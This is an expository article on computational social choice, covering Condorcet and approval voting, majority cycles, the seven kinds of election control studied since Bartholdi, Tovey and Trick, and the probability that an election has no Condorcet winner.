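# Elections without a unique winner: majority cycles, approval ties and what they mean for election control

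## Voting rules, winners and election control

Voting theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one choice. Computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, also studies how long it takes to work out who won and how long it would take somebody to work out how to rig the result. Election control is a form of rigging in which the person who runs the election changes its set-up without altering any ballots, for example by adding a candidate, removing voters from the roll or splitting the contest into two rounds. Whether such a change succeeds depends on what counts as winning. Some voting rules set a standard that every candidate can fail to meet, so nobody is elected, while others can leave several candidates tied for first place.

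### Elections and winner sets

An election consists of a finite set C of candidates and a collection V of votes. Two voters may cast identical votes, and both count. Depending on the voting rule, each vote is either a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst without ties, such as *b* > *c* > *a*, or an approval ballot, on which the voter says yes or no to each candidate.

When candidates are added or removed, voters keep their opinions of the others. A voter who ranks *b* > *c* > *a* ranks *b* > *a* once *c* drops out, and a voter who approves of *a* still approves of *a* whoever else enters. For approval ballots this is an idealisation, since a voter might well become choosier when a better candidate enters.

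A voting rule is a function that takes an election and returns a subset of the candidates, called the winner set. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) states that this subset may be empty, so an election with no winners is a valid result.

### Condorcet voting

A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a strict majority of voters prefers to each other candidate in one-on-one comparisons. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who compared candidates this way. Condorcet voting elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise.

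Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, give an example with seven voters and three candidates:

- two voters rank *c* > *a* > *b*
- one voter ranks *c* > *b* > *a*
- one voter ranks *b* > *a* > *c*
- one voter ranks *b* > *c* > *a*
- one voter ranks *a* > *b* > *c*
- one voter ranks *a* > *c* > *b*

Four of the seven voters prefer *c* to *a*, and a different group of four prefers *c* to *b*. So *c* is the Condorcet winner, although only three voters put *c* first and two put *c* last.

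An election can have at most one Condorcet winner, because two would each have to beat the other, and it can easily have none. In an example from Zorn's (2025) *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections*, seven voters rank four candidates, and *b* beats *a* by 5 to 2, *c* beats *b* by 4 to 3, and *a* beats *c* by 5 to 2. The fourth candidate, *d*, loses to both *a* and *b*. Since every candidate loses to at least one other, Condorcet voting returns the empty set. The loop through *a*, *b* and *c* is a majority cycle, which can arise even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. A tie can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks *c* > *a* > *b* and another ranks *a* > *c* > *b*, then *a* and *c* both beat *b* but tie with each other. Both are weak Condorcet winners, candidates who beat or tie every other candidate in pairwise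 majority contests, but neither is elected because Condorcet voting requires a winner to beat every other candidate.

Most of the methods that people recommend under Condorcet's name elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, which makes them Condorcet-consistent, and use a fallback when none exists. Zorn's seven votes show that the winner can depend on the fallback. A rule that elects only a Condorcet winner elects nobody here. The Copeland rule gives a candidate one point for each pairwise victory, and it elects *a* and *b*, with two points each. The maximin rule scores each candidate by the number of supporters the candidate had in their worst pairwise contest, and it elects *b* alone, with a score of three.

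A fallback for elections without a Condorcet winner guarantees at least one winner, but not a unique one. The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) contains an election with 12 voters and four candidates that has no Condorcet winner. The Schulze rule, a widely used Condorcet-consistent method that compares chains of pairwise victories, elects all four candidates. Below, "Condorcet voting" means the rule without any fallback.

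### Approval voting

Under approval voting, each voter says yes or no to every candidate, and the candidates with the most yes votes win. Suppose that four voters approve of the sets {*a*, *b*}, {*a*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}. Then *a* has three approvals and *b* and *c* have two each, so *a* wins alone. If a fifth voter approves only of *b*, the scores become three, three and two, and the winner set is {*a*, *b*}. Approval voting has no tie-break, so a group that needs exactly one officeholder must have another way to choose between them.

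### The strict-dominance requirement

Let N(*c*, *d*) be the number of voters who prefer *c* to *d*. Then *c* wins under Condorcet voting exactly when N(*c*, *d*) > N(*d*, *c*) for every other candidate *d*. For approval voting, let s(*c*) be the number of voters who approve of *c*. Then *c* is the only winner exactly when s(*c*) > s(*d*) for every other candidate *d*. Both conditions are instances of the strict-dominance requirement, which says that a winner must be strictly ahead of every rival, in pairwise majorities or in score.

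A Condorcet winner must strictly beat every other candidate in pairwise comparisons, so a single tie rules a candidate out. In approval voting, a candidate *c* wins if its approval score satisfies s(*c*) ≥ s(*d*) for every other candidate *d*, and the inequality must be strict only if the winner has to be unique.

The phrase "strictly dominant" has a different meaning in game theory, where one strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Here nobody chooses a strategy. The votes are fixed, and a candidate is compared with each rival candidate rather than across opponents' possible moves. A strictly dominant candidate also doesn't have to please every voter. In the seven-voter example, *c* is strictly dominant even though two voters ranked it last.

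### The chair and the seven kinds of control

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began the study of election control in 1992 with their paper *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* In their model, the chair is the person or body that runs the election, knows all the votes and tries to change the outcome by changing the election's structure. Control differs from manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences, and from bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to change their ballots.

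Assuming that the chair knows every vote is a strong assumption. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe defend it partly from experience, remarking that after long discussions the members of a university department mostly know where everyone stands. Their better argument is that full information is a special case of partial information, so if the problem is hard for a chair who knows every vote, the general problem is at least as hard.

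Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied seven kinds of control. Several of the everyday counterparts below come from *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010).

| Kind of control | What the chair does | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Brings in candidates from a given pool | Recruiting a spoiler |
| Deleting candidates | Removes up to *k* candidates | Pressing rivals to withdraw |
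| Partition of candidates | Splits the candidates into two groups; one group holds a preliminary election, and its survivors meet the whole of the other group in the final | A tournament in which some entrants skip the first round |
| Run-off partition of candidates | Splits the candidates into two groups; each holds a preliminary election, and the survivors meet in the final | Two semi-finals |
| Adding voters | Registers up to *k* voters from a given pool | A get-out-the-vote drive |
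| Deleting voters | Removes up to *k* voters | Vote suppression |
| Partition of voters | Splits the voters into two parts; each part votes on all the candidates, and the survivors face the whole electorate | Gerrymandering, or two subcommittees that each nominate someone |

When the chair partitions the candidates, all voters take part in every round, but when the chair partitions the voters, they vote together only in the final. If a preliminary election ends in a tie, the chair's chance of success depends on whether all the tied winners advance (ties-promote) or none do (ties-eliminate). Condorcet voting never produces tied winners, so the tie-handling rule doesn't affect it.

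The chair may change an election's structure either to make a chosen candidate win, which is called constructive control, or to prevent a chosen candidate from winning, which is called destructive control. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick considered only constructive control. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors added destructive control in a 2005 conference paper and its 2007 journal version. They did not allow the chair to delete the targeted candidate, since the chair could then succeed immediately under nearly every rule.

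The list has grown since, mainly through variants of the original seven. The 1992 paper set no limit on the number of added candidates, and later researchers added a version with a limit, which makes five kinds of adding and deleting. Three kinds of partition, each with two ways of handling ties, make six more. These eleven kinds with two goals give 22 types, and counting sole and shared victories separately doubles this to the 44 that Chavrimootoo and colleagues treat as standard. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton found seven pairs among them that coincide under every voting rule.

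### Immune, susceptible, vulnerable, resistant

Researchers classify voting rules by how they respond to each kind of control, using terms that date back to the 1992 paper. Hemaspaandra and colleagues define these terms for a chair who cares about sole winners.

A voting rule is **immune** to a type of control if that control can never turn failure into success for the chair. In constructive control, this means that no permitted action can make a candidate the sole winner who was not already. In destructive control, it means that no permitted action can stop a sole winner from being the sole winner. A rule that is not immune is **susceptible**, and one example of control turning failure into success is enough to prove it. The chair can still get the desired result under an immune rule, because the favoured candidate may already be the sole winner.

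A susceptible rule is **vulnerable** if a polynomial-time algorithm determines whether control can succeed in a given election, and **resistant** if this problem is NP-complete. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, since a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

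In control by adding voters, a proposed set of new voters can be checked quickly with one recount. Finding a set that works by trying every possibility can take far longer, because a pool of 40 unregistered voters has about 1.1 trillion subsets. Some newer papers require only NP-hardness for resistance, meaning that the control problem must be at least as hard as everything in NP but need not belong to NP. For Condorcet and approval voting the two definitions agree, because the winners can be computed quickly.

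Condorcet voting illustrates each label under constructive control. It is immune to adding candidates, because new candidates cannot change a pairwise contest that the chair's favourite has already failed to win. It is vulnerable to deleting candidates, because the chair only has to count and delete the rivals that the favourite does not beat. It is resistant to adding voters, where a new ballot can help the favourite in one pairwise contest and hurt it in another.

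### What a hardness result leaves open

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that computational difficulty could protect elections that no rule can make tamper-proof. But NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete, no fast algorithm solves it for every election, unless all problems in NP have fast algorithms. A fast algorithm could still solve it for almost every election people actually hold. Walsh (2011) reviewed the evidence on this point for dishonest voting in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, and Faliszewski and colleagues raise the same worry about control.

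Real electorates may also lack the structure that makes the problem hard. A hardness proof typically builds an artificial collection of votes that encodes another hard problem. Some of these collections cannot occur if voters have single-peaked preferences, which means the candidates can be lined up so that each voter likes them less the further they lie from a favourite on either side. Faliszewski and his co-authors report that, for such preferences, many manipulation and control problems that are NP-hard in general can be solved in polynomial time.

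A chair may also accept a successful action that is larger than necessary. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, studied how close a fast algorithm can come to the smallest successful action. Approval voting and Condorcet voting are both resistant to constructive control by adding voters. For approval voting, a fast algorithm finds a successful set of new voters whenever one exists, and the set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input size. But for Condorcet voting, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a loose approximation unless P = NP. The same holds for deleting voters. Two rules can therefore both be resistant and still differ in how much a fast algorithm helps a chair.

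The other labels are sturdier. Immunity holds in every election without exception, and the algorithm behind a vulnerability result works in every election too.

### No winner, one winner, several winners

An election can end with no winner, one winner or several. Condorcet voting can leave an election without a winner, but it is weakly resolute, meaning that it never elects more than one candidate. Approval voting can elect several candidates, and it is strongly voiced, meaning that it always elects someone when there is a candidate. A constructive chair who needs a sole winner succeeds only if the chair's preferred candidate wins alone. A destructive chair who wants to unseat a sole winner succeeds if another candidate wins alone or, if the rule allows it, if the election ends in a tie or without a winner.

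Adding one voter to each of the earlier examples ends a sole victory, but with different results. In the seven-voter Condorcet election, an eighth voter who ranks *a* > *c* > *b* turns *c*'s victory over *a* into a 4–4 tie. Neither candidate now beats the other, so nobody is elected. In the approval election, the fifth voter, who approved only of *b*, left *a* tied with *b*, and both won.

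## How majority cycles leave no Condorcet winner

Three voters are enough to produce a majority cycle. For example, their votes can be *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, where *abc* means the ranking *a* > *b* > *c*. Each row of the table shows whom the voters prefer in one pairwise contest.

| Contest | Voter 1 (*abc*) | Voter 2 (*bca*) | Voter 3 (*cab*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *a* wins 2–1 |
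| *b* against *c* | *b* | *b* | *c* | *b* wins 2–1 |
| *c* against *a* | *a* | *c* | *c* | *c* wins 2–1 |

Candidate *a* loses to *c*, *b* loses to *a*, and *c* loses to *b*. Nobody beats both rivals, so Condorcet voting elects nobody.

A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can't pick a single winner from these ballots either. Renaming *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* gives the same three ballots, so such a rule has to elect all three candidates or none. In *Cycles and Social Choice*, Schwartz describes any choice from a cycle as unstable under majority rule, because some voters can replace it with a candidate they like more. If the group settles on *a*, voters 2 and 3 can replace *a* with *c*. Voters 1 and 2 can then replace *c* with *b*, and voters 1 and 3 can bring back *a*.

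### Why consistent voters can produce an inconsistent majority

A preference is transitive if anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. All three ballots are transitive, but the majority preference is not. This is possible because each majority is a different pair of voters. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *a* to *b*, voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, and voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*, as *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) shows for the same kind of example. No single group holds all three preferences. Felsenthal (2010) includes this in the definition of the paradox, which can arise when the various majorities are "composed of different persons".

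Only voter 1 belongs to both the majority for *a* over *b* and the majority for *b* over *c*, and the other two voters outvote voter 1 on *a* against *c*. If the same two voters had formed both majorities, they would both have preferred *a* to *c*, and *a* would have won.

The same reasoning gives a bound for larger electorates. Suppose that *x* out of *n* voters prefer *a* to *b* and that *y* of them prefer *b* to *c*. At least *x* + *y* − *n* voters belong to both groups, and transitivity guarantees only that these voters prefer *a* to *c*. With 100 voters and two majorities of 60, the overlap can be as small as 20, as when 20 voters rank *abc*, 40 rank *bca* and 40 rank *cab*. Then *a* beats *b* by 60 to 40, *b* beats *c* by 60 to 40, and *c* beats *a* by 80 to 20. If both majorities exceed three quarters of the voters, though, more than half of the voters belong to both, and *a* must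 beat *c*.

The result of a pairwise contest depends only on how each voter ranks the two candidates in it. This is one of the conditions in the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions unless one voter dictates the result. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except transitivity, so its result need not be a ranking.

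### Never more than one Condorcet winner

An election can have at most one Condorcet winner. If *c* and *d* were both Condorcet winners, N(*c*, *d*) > N(*d*, *c*) and N(*d*, *c*) > N(*c*, *d*) would both hold, which is impossible. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) gives this proof for an odd number of voters, but it also holds for an even number. The proof doesn't depend on transitivity or on any third candidate.

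It does depend on the word "strict", since weak Condorcet winners who tie with each other can coexist.

### Cycles in odd electorates, ties in even ones

Whether a cycle or a tie can empty the winner set depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even.

Let *n* be the number of voters, each with a strict ranking. In any contest N(*c*, *d*) + N(*d*, *c*) = *n*. If *n* is odd, the two numbers cannot be equal, so an odd electorate never produces a pairwise tie, a fact that *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) also uses. An odd electorate without a Condorcet winner must therefore contain a cycle:

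1. Every candidate loses to somebody. Start with any candidate, move to one who beats that candidate, then to one who beats the new candidate, and so on.
2. The list of candidates is finite, so the walk eventually returns to a candidate it has already visited. The stretch between the two visits is a loop of majorities. It has at least three members, because two candidates cannot beat each other.
3. If the loop has more than three members, take three neighbours *x*, *y* and *z*, where *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*. If *z* beats *x*, these three form a majority cycle. If *x* beats *z*, leave out *y*, which makes the loop one member shorter. Repeat until three are left.

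With an even number of voters, a single tie can leave an election without a Condorcet winner. Condorcet voting elects nobody when two voters rank *ab* and *ba*, although two candidates cannot form a cycle. A tie can also block a candidate whom nobody defeats. With the four votes *acb*, *acb*, *bac* and *cba*, candidate *a* beats *c* 3–1, *c* beats *b* 3–1, and *a* and *b* tie 2–2. Candidate *a* is the only weak Condorcet winner, but Condorcet voting elects nobody because *a* does not beat *b*.

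Electorates with an even number of voters can also have cycles. Two copies of the three-voter profile give a cycle with majorities of 4 to 2. Cycles and ties can occur together, as in the four votes *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc*. Here *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*, all by 3 to 1, while *a* ties with *c* and *b* ties with *d*. Step 3 fails for this profile because the ties rule out any cycle of three candidates.

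When an election has no Condorcet winner, checking for a weak Condorcet winner separates the two causes. If there is one, that candidate has lost to nobody, and only ties keep them from being a Condorcet winner. If there is none, every candidate has lost a contest, and the walk in steps 1 and 2 leads to a loop.

The margin of *c* over *d* is N(*c*, *d*) − N(*d*, *c*) = *n* − 2N(*d*, *c*), so it is odd when *n* is odd and even when *n* is even. The margins in an election are therefore all odd or all even, which *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) proves by splitting the voters into two blocs. One more ballot changes every margin by exactly one. It can reduce a one-vote lead to a tie, as it did for *c* when the eighth voter arrived, but turning that lead into a defeat takes at least two ballots.

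### Cycles below the top

An election with a majority cycle still has a Condorcet winner if a candidate outside the cycle beats every other candidate. For example, if a candidate *d* joins the three-voter profile and every voter ranks *d* first, the votes become *dabc*, *dbca* and *dcab*. Candidates *a*, *b* and *c* still form a cycle, but *d* beats each of them by 3 to 0 and is the Condorcet winner. If every voter ranks *d* last instead, *d* loses to all three and each of them loses to another member of the cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

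The Smith set, which gives "at the top" a precise meaning, is the smallest non-empty group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. It is named after John H. Smith, who wrote about such groups in 1973. The set is {*a*, *b*, *c*} when *d* is in last place and {*d*} when *d* is in first place.

Every election has exactly one Smith set. At least one group meets the condition, because the set of all candidates has nobody outside it to beat. If two groups meet it, one must contain the other. Otherwise some *x* would belong only to the first group and some *y* only to the second, and each would have to beat the other. The groups that meet the condition are therefore nested, and the smallest is the Smith set.

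A Condorcet winner exists exactly when the Smith set has a single member. If the set has several members, each fails to beat at least one of the others, since a member who beat them all would be the Smith set alone. Removing every candidate outside the Smith set would neither create nor eliminate a Condorcet winner.

The Smith set can be larger than a majority cycle within it. In Zorn's election with seven voters, *a*, *b* and *c* form a cycle, and *d* loses to both *a* and *b*. But *d* beats *c*, so the Smith set contains all four candidates. A tie can also enlarge the Smith set. With the votes *acb*, *acb*, *bac* and *cba*, nobody defeats *a*, but *a* only ties with *b*, and *b* loses to *c*, so all three belong to it.

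### McGarvey's theorem: any pattern can occur

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majorities can form any pattern. For any assignment of a winner or a tie to each pair of candidates, some collection of transitive ballots produces exactly those results, so cycles are not limited to special arrangements like the examples so far.

The proof is a recipe, which *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* works through with four candidates. To make *a* beat *b*, add two ballots:

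- *abcd*, which starts with *a* and *b* and then lists the others
- *dcab*, which lists the others in reverse order and ends with *a* and *b*

Both ballots rank *a* above *b* but rank every other pair in opposite orders. Together they put *a* two votes ahead of *b* and change no other margin. One can therefore settle each contest separately, with two such ballots for every pair that should have a winner. A pair that should tie needs no ballots, or two exactly opposite ones.

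For the cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, the recipe gives these ballots:

| Wanted result | Ballots to add |
|---|---|
| *a* beats *b* | *abc*, *cab* |
| *b* beats *c* | *bca*, *abc* |
| *c* beats *a* | *cab*, *bca* |

The outcome is the three-voter profile with every ballot doubled, so each majority is 4 to 2. The same construction produces the four votes that left *a* undefeated but unelected. The votes *acb* and *bac* make *a* beat *c*, *cba* and *acb* make *c* beat *b*, and no votes are added for *a* and *b*, so they tie.

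*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) gives another way to build such profiles. It starts with one copy of every possible ranking, which makes every contest a tie. To make *a* beat *b*, the method swaps them on each ballot that ranks *b* first and *a* second. With three candidates, this produces the same six ballots as McGarvey's method.

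McGarvey's method always uses an even number of voters. If the pattern contains no ties, adding one more ballot, whatever its ranking, makes the number odd without changing any result, because each margin of two becomes one or three. A pattern with a tie requires an even number of voters.

For *m* candidates the recipe takes up to *m*(*m* − 1) voters, or 90 for ten candidates, but far fewer are enough. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) traces the improvements for patterns without ties. Stearns reduced the number to *m* + 2 in 1959, and in 1964 Erdős and Moser found a construction whose number of voters grows in proportion to *m*/log *m*. An earlier lower bound by Stearns shows that no construction can have a slower rate of growth.

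A committee of fixed size cannot produce every pattern of majority preferences. According to Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, three voters can produce every tie-free pattern on up to seven candidates but not every one on eight. Five voters can produce every tie-free pattern on up to twelve candidates, but they found patterns on 22 candidates that five voters cannot produce. The exact limit for five voters is unknown. The first pattern they found in this search that five voters cannot produce has 23 candidates, each of whom beats exactly eleven others. Earlier researchers had left that case open after running a general-purpose solver for six weeks, and the new search settled it in 22 hours on a laptop.

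Despite these limits, a small committee can still have no Condorcet winner. This can happen with just three voters and any number of candidates from three up, if the voters rank the top three *abc*, *bca* and *cab* and put all the others below.

### What Condorcet wrote in 1785

Condorcet discussed these problems in the preface to a long book on probability and majority decisions, and Barnett (2020) translates the relevant passages in *The French Connection*. Condorcet first imagined 60 voters, of whom 23 put *a* first, 19 put *b* first and 18 put *c* first. He chose their lower preferences so that *c* beats *a* by 37 to 23 and *b* by 41 to 19. Majorities therefore prefer *c* to each rival even though *c* has the fewest first places, and Condorcet used this to argue that voters should rank all the candidates.

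He then kept the same first places and changed the lower rankings, so the 60 ballots became 23 of *abc*, 17 of *bca*, 2 of *bac*, 10 of *cab* and 8 of *cba*. Now *a* beats *b* by 33 to 27, *b* beats *c* by 42 to 18, and *c* beats *a* by 35 to 25. Condorcet treated each result as a proposition, such as "*a* is better than *b*", and wrote that the three together form a system that "implies contradiction".

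Condorcet expressed election results as propositions, which can be true or false, because he regarded an election as a way of finding the right answer. He also counted the possible systems of propositions, each with one proposition per pair of candidates. With three candidates there are eight systems, of which six are consistent. With four there are 64, of which 24 are consistent, and with five there are 1,024, of which 120 are. McGarvey's theorem implies that a real vote can produce any of these systems, including the contradictory ones.

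A cycle among some of the candidates doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. Of the 64 possible systems of majority results for four candidates, 32 have a Condorcet winner, because any of the four can be the winner and the three contests among the others can then go eight ways. In eight of these 32, the other three candidates form a cycle. The share of systems with a Condorcet winner falls as candidates are added, from six out of eight with three candidates to 320 out of 1,024 with five. These shares don't estimate how often real elections lack a Condorcet winner, because real votes don't produce all systems equally often.

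Condorcet voting is named after Condorcet, but it isn't the method he recommended. Barnett reports that Condorcet's rule for a group that has to elect someone was to accept the propositions in order, from the largest majority to the smallest, and to disregard the weaker ones once the stronger ones had determined a winner. In the election with 60 voters, this rule keeps *b* over *c* (42 votes) and *c* over *a* (35 votes) and elects *b*. His fuller account for more candidates is so unclear that scholars were still proposing interpretations of it two centuries later.

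### How large a majority excludes cycles

Condorcet added that contradictory systems cannot arise if one candidate has more than half of the first places, or if a proposition needs "a plurality of one third" to pass, meaning a lead of a third of the votes (two thirds against one third). The lead has to be slightly larger, because the majorities in the three-voter cycle are exactly two thirds, but any share above two thirds is enough for three candidates. A voter with a transitive ranking can agree with the majority in at most two of the three contests in a cycle, so among *n* voters the three majorities together contain at most 2*n* votes, and the smallest contains at most two thirds of *n*. The same count shows that in a cycle of *m* candidates the smallest majority is at most (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters. The four votes *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc* reach that limit, with four majorities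 of three quarters.

The Nakamura number extends this to other decision rules. A group of voters is winning if it is large enough to impose its preference between two candidates, and the Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. Kenjiro Nakamura, a Japanese game theorist, proved in 1979 that a rule always leaves at least one candidate undefeated exactly when there are fewer candidates than this number. For simple majority the number is three. In the three-voter cycle, for example, any two voters form a winning group, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. The exception is an electorate of four, where a majority requires three votes. The number is then four, so no cycle among three candidates can arise. In general, a threshold excludes cycles among *m* candidates exactly when it is above (*m* − 1)/*m*, or nine tenths for ten candidates.

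A higher threshold guarantees an undefeated candidate, but not one who defeats every rival. If the three voters with *abc*, *bca* and *cab* had to agree unanimously for one candidate to defeat another, no candidate would defeat any other, so a rule that requires a victory over every rival would still elect nobody.

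## How often there is no Condorcet winner

Each of three voters can rank three candidates in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. Twelve of these are majority cycles. In a cycle, the three ballots are either *abc*, *bca* and *cab* or *acb*, *cba* and *bac*, and the voters can divide up each set in six ways. If all 216 profiles are equally likely, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

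Voting theorists call this assumption impartial culture. Each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Nobody expects real voters to behave like this, but the assumption makes the probability computable and provides a benchmark for real elections.

### Odd and even electorates

For an odd number of voters *n* and any number of candidates *m*, a short argument gives the exact probability. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, set it out as follows:

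1. Let every voter give every candidate a random score between 0 and 1, and rank the candidates by score. All rankings are then equally likely.
2. Fix the scores *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ that candidate *a* receives. Voter *i* scores a given rival lower than *a* with probability *u*ᵢ. Let W(*u*) be the probability that this happens with more than half of the voters, so that *a* beats the rival.
3. The rivals' scores are independent of each other, so *a* beats all *m* − 1 rivals with probability W(*u*) to the power *m* − 1.
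4. Average this over all possible scores for *a*, and multiply by *m*, because each candidate has the same chance and at most one can be the Condorcet winner.

With three voters and three candidates, the average in step 4 is 17/54, so the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner is three times that, or 17/18. The other 1/18 is the 12 profiles out of 216 that have no Condorcet winner.

With five voters there is no Condorcet winner slightly more often, in 6.9% of cases, and with 101 voters in 8.7%. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published the limit for very large electorates in 1952 without explaining how he had found it. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, 2005) gives a full proof. Four of the six possible rankings put *a* first or last, and a voter with one of these takes the same side in *a*'s contests with *b* and *c*. The other two put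 *a* in the middle, so the voter favors *a* in one contest and not the other. The correlation between *a*'s two margins is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. In a large electorate the margins follow a normal distribution with that correlation, and the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π. Multiplying by three for the three candidates gives a 91.2% chance of a Condorcet winner, so 8.8% of elections have none.

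The same method covers more candidates, though the formulas soon need numerical integration. In a very large electorate the results are:

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 37% |

Jerry Kelly conjectured in 1974 that adding voters or candidates makes a Condorcet winner less likely under impartial culture. Kim and Shin proved this in October 2026 for odd numbers of voters. With at least three candidates, adding two voters always lowers the probability, and with at least three voters, adding a candidate does too. Their proof doesn't extend to even numbers of voters, because two candidates can then tie.

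Ties matter a great deal in small groups. Two voters produce a Condorcet winner only if they agree on their first choice, which with three candidates happens a third of the time. Counting profiles in the same way for other small electorates, and using the normal approximation for 100 voters, gives these figures for three candidates:

| Voters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
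| No Condorcet winner | 66.7% | 5.6% | 55.6% | 6.9% | 49.1% | about 20% | 8.7% |

A committee of four that votes at random is thus ten times as likely as a committee of three to elect nobody. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) plots the same zigzag. The curves for even and odd numbers of voters eventually meet because the chance of a tie between two given candidates shrinks. By Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's bound, that chance is about 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of voters, or 8% for 100 voters and 0.8% for 10,000.

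### Few voters and many candidates

Most of this work concerns elections with many voters and a handful of candidates. A hiring panel or a group of friends choosing a holiday rental has few voters and many candidates. Sauermann studied this case under impartial culture, with a fixed odd number 2*k* − 1 of voters and a growing number *m* of candidates, and proved that the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to *m* to the power −(*k* − 1)/*k*. Robert May had proved the case of three voters in 1971, but the order of magnitude for five or more voters remained unknown for about fifty years.

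For three voters, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among *m* candidates is close to 2.78 divided by the square root of *m*, or about 28% for 100 candidates and 9% for 1,000. The exponent of *m* is −1/2 for three voters, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose a fraction *x* of the rivals rank above *a* on each ballot. A given rival beats *a* if at least *k* voters rank that rival higher, which has a probability of roughly *x* to the power *k*. For *a* to beat all of its roughly *m* rivals, this probability must be at most about 1/*m*, so *x* can be at most about *m* to the power −1/*k*. The probability that *a* ranks this high on all 2*k* − 1 ballots is about *m* to the power −(2*k* − 1)/*k*. Multiplying by *m*, since any candidate could be the winner, gives Sauermann's exponent. With three voters and 100 candidates,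 a winner typically has to be in roughly the top ten on every ballot.

A large electorate doesn't stop the probability of a Condorcet winner from falling as the number of candidates grows. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, proves that the probability tends to zero as voters and candidates both increase, if the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of candidates. Whether a weaker condition would be enough is an open question.

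### The worst case is a lopsided electorate

Sauermann's second theorem shows that, when voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, a Condorcet winner is least likely under a distribution that uses only *m* rankings. These are the rankings that start somewhere on a fixed circle of candidates and go round it once. For three candidates they are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, each with probability 1/3. The theorem refutes the view that impartial culture is the worst case, which seems natural because impartial culture has no agreement among voters. William Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on Condorcet's paradox, had argued for that view.

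Under this distribution each candidate has a predecessor on the circle whom nearly everyone prefers. Voters rank *b* above *a* only if their ranking starts at *b*, so *b* can beat *a* only if a majority of voters draw that very ranking. A Condorcet winner therefore exists exactly when more than half of the voters draw the same ranking. With 2*k* − 1 voters, the probability of this is

(1/*m*^(2*k*−2)) × the sum, for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1, of (2*k*−1 choose *j*) × (*m* − 1)^*j*.

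For three voters and three candidates, *k* = 2 and *m* = 3, so the formula gives (1 + 3 × 2)/9 = 7/9. Counting the cases directly gives the same result. Three voters can draw from three rankings in 27 ways. In six of these, all three rankings differ and form a cycle. In the other 21, at least two voters share a ranking and their favourite wins, which gives 21/27 = 7/9. So whatever the distribution, with three independent voters and three candidates there is a Condorcet winner at least 7/9 of the time (about 77.8%), compared with 94.4% under impartial culture.

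The gap widens quickly as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters and three candidates, a Condorcet winner exists in about 91% of cases under impartial culture and in fewer than one in 1,000 under the circular distribution. Under the circular distribution, each candidate can expect to lose one contest by two to one, and with 101 voters chance almost never reverses that. Gehrlein had expected the paradox to be most likely when voters were evenly balanced between every pair of candidates, but the circular distribution is far from balanced between neighbours on the circle, even though it treats all candidates alike. In 2005, Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari also announced a solution for the minimum probability of a Condorcet winner, for any number of voters and candidates.

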